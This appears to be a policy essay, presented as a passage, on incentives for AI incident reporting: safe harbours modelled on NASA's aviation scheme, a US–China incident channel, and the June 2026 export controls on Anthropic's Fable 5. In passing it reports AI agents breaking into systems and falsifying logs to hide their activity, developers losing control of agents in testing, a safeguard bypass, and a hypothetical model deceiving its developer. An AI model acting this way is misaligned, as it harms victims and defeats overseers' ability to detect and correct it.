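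These laws therefore compel reports mainly where they are least needed. A developer could hardly hide an accident that killed 50 people, so q would be close to 1 and the developer would have good reason to report it even without a law. Neither state clearly requires a developer to report a break-in that the victim never noticed, which is much easier to hide. The EU's voluntary code does better, setting a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

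The American fines are also small. They apply to developers with more than US$500 million in annual revenue, so a fine of US$1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. If a developer had a 30 percent chance of being caught, it would expect to pay US$300,000 for not reporting an incident.

Confidentiality lowers R somewhat by keeping a report away from customers and competitors. It does not stop a regulator from using the report, and California's emergency office may pass reports to other state agencies. None of the three laws offers a safe harbour, a legal promise that a report made in good faith will not be used to penalise the party that made it.

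Lawmakers are extending the duty to report faster than they are protecting those who comply. The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, may return with wider incident reporting, and Democrats have signalled that they will investigate AI companies' disclosures after taking control of Congress in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Australia is considering mandatory reports of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. New York's attorney general has created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and encouraged AI workers to become whistleblowers (Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026)), which should raise q.

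### How US aviation protects people who report

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Some weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly survived the same misunderstanding. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines. In response, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme. It handed the scheme to the space agency NASA in 1976 because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

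A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes a mistake can send NASA a report. NASA staff remove the names, return proof of filing to the sender and publish the lessons from the case. The FAA may not use the report to punish the sender. If it learns of the violation some other way, it can still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension for pilots who filed within ten days.

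The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or conduct that shows the person is unfit to fly. It is also unavailable to anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years, and it does not prevent an injured passenger from suing.

A separate scheme for airlines is a better model for AI companies. An airline can avoid a fine if it discloses an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation at once, and makes a lasting fix that the FAA accepts. Under such rules, Anthropic's July report would have had a good chance of qualifying, because the company halted the tests on the first day and told victims who had noticed nothing. The Medicare notice would probably have come too late. The Hugging Face attack did enough damage that it might count as an accident, and its victim had already made it public.

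People have sent NASA more than two million reports, so they evidently trust its reporting system. It is harder to say how much safer the system made flying, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Removing names from reports would work less well in AI, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers. Most readers could guess which developer had lost control of 700 agents.

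### What would a safe harbour for AI look like?

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries. They set out the choices designers must make, including whether reports are compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and whether events that caused no harm count. The last choice matters most for the 2026 cases, because nearly all of them were warnings more than disasters.

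Some research uses "safe harbour" for a different protection. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that developers promise not to take legal action against outside researchers who test models in good faith and report flaws. This promise would raise q, whereas protecting developers from penalties would lower R. The two proposals complement each other because a company is more likely to report a flaw that an outsider may soon find.

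Official guidance so far has mostly covered procedure. On 16 October three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI, including how to report them. The FTC or a state could still fine a company that follows them.

Critics of safe harbours object that a company could test carelessly, report whatever went wrong, and escape the consequences. This is a strong objection to general immunity, which would leave victims to bear the harm from a company's mistakes and remove much of the company's reason to prevent them.

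Liability for the harm should be separate from penalties for the report. A company that broke into somebody's systems would still pay for the damage, and a court could still order it to make its tests safer. The safe harbour would cover only fines and other sanctions that a regulator based on the report itself. Suppose, using invented values, that an incident did 50 worth of harm and that reporting it would bring another 30 in fines and legal costs. Staying silent would cost the company 10 in damage that an early report would have prevented, and there is a 30 percent chance that outsiders would find out.

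A company that reports loses 80. One that stays silent expects to lose 10 + 0.3 × (80 + P), where P is the added penalty for concealment, so a company reports only if P exceeds about 153. If a safe harbour removes 30 of the 80 for companies that report, but not for those caught hiding an incident, a company that reports still pays in full for the harm but loses only 50, and P has to exceed only about 53.

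Protection alone does not work in this example. Without an added penalty for concealment, a company expects to lose 34 by staying silent and 50 by reporting. Liability for the harm gives companies a reason to stay silent, but it should remain, so the penalty for concealment must be large enough to outweigh it. A maximum fine of US$1 million would rarely be large enough.

The exclusions would need as much care as the protection. A reasonable rule would deny protection to a company that reported late, failed to tell the victim, or let the same failure happen again after promising to fix it. It should also let regulators act on evidence they obtained elsewhere, or companies would rush to report whatever an investigator was about to find. Deliberate risk-taking is the hardest exclusion to write. California alleges that OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate and tested anyway. A regulator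 would have to decide whether that counts as an accident to determine whether the safe harbour applied.

A safe harbour also has to bind everyone who can impose a penalty. OpenAI has faced questions from the Senate, the FTC, California and Australia over overlapping sets of incidents. A promise from the FTC would not have stopped the California attorney general's lawsuit. Even a promise from Congress that overrode state law would not have bound Australia.

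## Would states report AI incidents to one another?

States have no general duty to report AI incidents to one another as they do with outbreaks. The nearest equivalent is a channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026, and its terms are still unsettled. A government would probably use such a channel if an incident had reached the other country's computers, because the incident could look like an attack if the government said nothing. It would have much less reason to report an incident that only one company knew about.

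### What have governments agreed?

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal left out export controls on chips, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

Five days later, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". (SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI.) The White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has only that one sentence about the channel. The Chinese statement is almost identical but refers to "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither text obliges a government to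 report anything, defines an incident, sets a deadline or names the office that would receive reports.

Both governments also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, but should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer communication to prevent AI safety risks. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not take major military actions on its own, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He did not announce that the incident channel was working.

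Other international arrangements do even less to pass warnings between governments. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a voluntary common reporting framework for AI incidents. It lists 29 items of information, seven of which a complete report must include. This makes records from different countries easier to compare, but the framework does not require anyone to send reports.

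National AI safety institutes, including Britain's, formed an international network in 2024 to compare methods and run joint tests. China was not a founding member. An institute may learn of a weakness in a foreign model early, because companies let some institutes test models before release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that Britain's institute helped test the safeguards on the company's Fable 5 model before launch. But that information came through a company, and no agreement required one government to pass it to another.

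The European Union's AI Act requires its members' national authorities to notify the European Commission of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. This duty does not include warning the United States or China.

### What would an incident channel need?

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in times of tension, but says its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

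These requirements closely resemble the IHR's rules on surveillance, notification and confidentiality, though VOA's experts do not mention the IHR. Unlike Article 43 of the IHR, Triolo's list does not limit what the other country may do once it has the report.

Chinese and Western scientists proposed that national AI authorities commit to incident reporting, model registration, and emergency plans at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice in September 2024. Their proposal would cover more countries than a bilateral channel, but it too focuses on getting information from companies and governments.

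The best argument for a channel comes from the researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he wrote, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". By this argument, a government has a selfish reason to report even if it cares nothing for the other country's safety. Countries seldom have this reason to report an outbreak, because they seldom have to worry that it will be mistaken for an attack.

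Sceptics mostly doubt that the two governments will agree on much beyond this. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. These objections don't rule out a narrow channel for reporting intrusions, but they count against a general duty to report incidents.

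### What would correspond to a travel ban?

If a country reported an AI incident, other governments might block its models, stop buying them, cut off its access to chips or restrict its data links. Governments have already taken the first three measures, though rarely in response to a reported incident.

| Restriction | What prompted it | How quickly it came | Did a developer disclose an incident first? |
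|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against ChatGPT, March 2023 | A data breach, and objections to how OpenAI collected data | 10 days after the breach | Yes |
| Italy's block on DeepSeek, January 2025 | Poor answers about users' data | 2 days after the regulator asked | No |
| Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label on Anthropic, March 2026 | A wider dispute with the Trump administration | During the dispute | No |
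| US export controls on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | A way around one model's safeguards | Days after launch | No, another company reportedly found the flaw |
| US limits on remote access to advanced chips, November 2026 | Concern about Chinese access to chips | Three days before the Shenzhen meeting | No |

Italy's order against ChatGPT comes closest to a penalty for disclosure. On 20 March 2023, a bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats and exposed some subscribers' payment details. OpenAI took the service offline and, four days later, published an explanation. On 30 March, Italy's data protection authority cited the breach when it ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The authority might well have issued the same order if OpenAI had stayed silent, because users had already posted screenshots of the bug, and the authority also objected that OpenAI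 had no legal basis for training on people's data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April after making changes.

The Pentagon's label is the closest thing to a procurement ban. The government generally reserves it for firms linked to foreign adversaries, and had reportedly never applied it publicly to an American company before. A federal judge paused it with a preliminary injunction, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

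China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the new chip rule (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The chip controls already in place may make China more willing to report incidents, because in Malani and Laxminarayan's model of outbreaks, a country that already faces restrictions has less to lose by reporting, and China faces many. But the November rule shows that the United States can still tighten the controls, which may make China less willing to report. The American proposal for the channel left out chip controls, so it did not assure China that the United States wouldn't use an incident report to justify the next rule.

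### The suspension of Fable 5

The export controls of June 2026 show that a government can force a company to withdraw an AI product quickly and with little explanation. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that day. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

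Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and use it to find weaknesses in software (BetaKit's *Canadians can once again access Anthropic’s Fable after US lifts ban*). Anthropic said that the order gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known weaknesses, which it said other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, and the government may have known more than it told the company.

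The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. It had eased them the week before for selected American companies and agencies that used Mythos (NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026)). Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier to detect and block requests resembling the reported technique. Neither side said whether the classifier was the reason the government lifted the controls.

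Article 43 does not apply to AI models, but its tests are a useful way to judge the order. The government did well on duration, because it ended the order long before a three-month review would have been due, but it did badly on explanation. Blocking only the particular technique would have been less restrictive once that block was ready, so a suspension of a few days would have been easier to defend than one of 18 days. If Anthropic was right about other models, the order also did little to keep the capability from attackers. Canada's Omicron ban had a similar weakness, because most of the country's imported infections came from the United States, which the ban did not cover.

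This loss could discourage openness, even though Anthropic did not suffer it for reporting an incident. Amazon, which reportedly found the flaw, also lost a product because it offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Other companies might now hesitate to report such flaws to the government, and developers might let fewer outsiders test their models. These are inferences from the incentives, and nobody has shown that either has happened.

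### How do AI incidents differ from outbreaks?

News of an outbreak can get out through patients' doctors and relatives. An AI incident may leave traces only in one company's records, so the government that is supposed to report it may not know about it, and the company may not either. VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. But companies can store records for months and search them again, as Anthropic did when it found its earlier break-ins. An inspector with access to those records could establish when a company knew about an incident more easily than WHO can reconstruct what a health ministry knew. It is hard to imagine either China or the United States giving the other that access.

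The reporting condition used earlier, A + G + qP > R(1 − q), shows why the kind of incident matters. Suppose a model deceives its developer during a test but harms nobody outside the company. This example uses invented values: 5 for the help a report would bring (A), 5 for the harm of staying silent (G), 40 for the added penalty if the concealment comes out (P), 60 for the loss from foreign restrictions (R), and a 10 percent chance of discovery (q). The left side is 14 and the right side is 54, so the government stays silent. It would report only if the loss from restrictions fell below about 16.

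Now suppose the developer's agents get into a rival country's power network. The rival will probably notice and trace them, so q rises to 0.6. Silence also risks retaliation for what looks like an attack, so G rises to 50. The left-hand side becomes 79 and the right-hand side 24, so the government would report even if the expected restrictions doubled.

**Protecting a strategic industry.** Health ministries come under pressure to protect tourism, which gives a country no military advantage. Both the United States and China regard AI as a strategic asset, and Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead. McGuire points out that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each government therefore has a reason to hide failures that would drive away its developers' foreign customers or lead to new rules at home. But the Fable order shows that the United States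 will sometimes shut down a leading American product on security grounds, though critics said this gave Chinese developers time to catch up.

Military incidents would be harder still to report. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, Biddle (2026) blames AI for a near-clash between the two countries. After an event like that, each side would want to know what had gone wrong with the other's systems, but an honest answer could show an adversary how to make them fail again. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. That would help them avoid war in the first hour without requiring either side to explain the fault.

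**Revealing a weakness.** Civilian reports carry a milder form of the same risk. Publishing a virus genome helps other countries make tests and vaccines, and does not usually leave the reporting country more exposed to the disease. But a description of how someone bypassed a model's safeguards can help other attackers until the developer fixes the flaw. A report might also reveal how capable an unreleased model is, or security weaknesses that would let a thief steal it. A government could reduce this risk by reporting what the agents did to the other country's computers and withholding the method until the flaw was fixed. The other country mostly needs to know which systems the agents entered, when, and whether they have stopped.

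A travel ban usually begins after the disease has arrived, and it cannot undo the infections already there. By contrast, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off everywhere at once, as Anthropic did. A government therefore has a much better case for restricting such a model over a dangerous fault than most governments had for restricting travel over Omicron or Ebola. A blanket rule against restricting AI products after a report would be a bad one.

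The advantage disappears if the developer has released the model for anyone to download, because a ban cannot remove the copies. Controls on digital goods in general have fared far worse than controls on physical goods, as Sherman (2026) notes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*. Cutting off new chips is an even weaker response to a faulty model, because the model can keep running on the chips its developer already has. It would look much more like the food bans against Peru than like a safety precaution.

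### What would an Article 43 for AI require?

An AI rule would have to say what states must report before it could limit how others respond. The experts in VOA's article disagree about what states should have to report. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country could trigger a notification. Chan expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. The 1969 health rules are a reason to choose the broader option, or at least to add a general category for unfamiliar events, because their list of known diseases did not oblige China to report SARS. But OpenAI alone has lost control of agents so often during testing that a very low threshold could make serious reports hard to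 find among minor ones.

The deadline should start when the company finds the incident, whereas under the IHR it starts when the government has assessed the event. A 24-hour deadline that began when the US government heard of the Medicare breach would not have shortened the weeks OpenAI waited before telling Australia.

A receiving government could then owe four duties if it restricted the product. These follow from the health record and are not part of the US–China agreement:

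- give its evidence to the reporting government within 48 hours;
- restrict only the faulty model or function, if that would protect its people equally well;
- state what the developer must fix to have the restriction lifted;
- end the restriction after a fixed period unless new evidence justifies a renewal.

Governments may well neglect the duty to explain their restrictions, since most did not even notify WHO of those they imposed early in the COVID-19 pandemic. AI regulators might do better because they act against a few products rather than whole populations, but the Fable order gives little reason to expect prompt explanations.

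An expiry date is useful, but a government can easily renew the measure, as CDC repeatedly did with its Ebola order for Uganda. A stated condition for lifting the measure would help more, and it should be easier to write for software than for an outbreak. A regulator can require a developer to block a particular technique and then test whether the block works, while no health ministry can promise that nobody will ever cross its border with Ebola.

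The rule would also need someone other than the two governments to judge the evidence. WHO's advice was not binding, but Uganda could at least cite it against the American ban. The US–China agreement does not provide for such a body. The national safety institutes have much of the technical skill, but each belongs to a government, so neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept the other's institute as impartial.

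The health record also does not suggest that states would obey the limits merely because they had signed them. They may be more likely to comply in the case of AI. The countries that lost most by reporting outbreaks were often poor and could not retaliate, while the states with the most AI incidents to report are likely to be the United States and China, where many of the leading developers are. Each expects to need the other's restraint one day and can do real damage if the other does not show it. This could sustain a narrow agreement between them without a tribunal. It would do much less for a smaller country with one promising AI company, because that country's government would have about as much power to resist an American ban as Uganda had.
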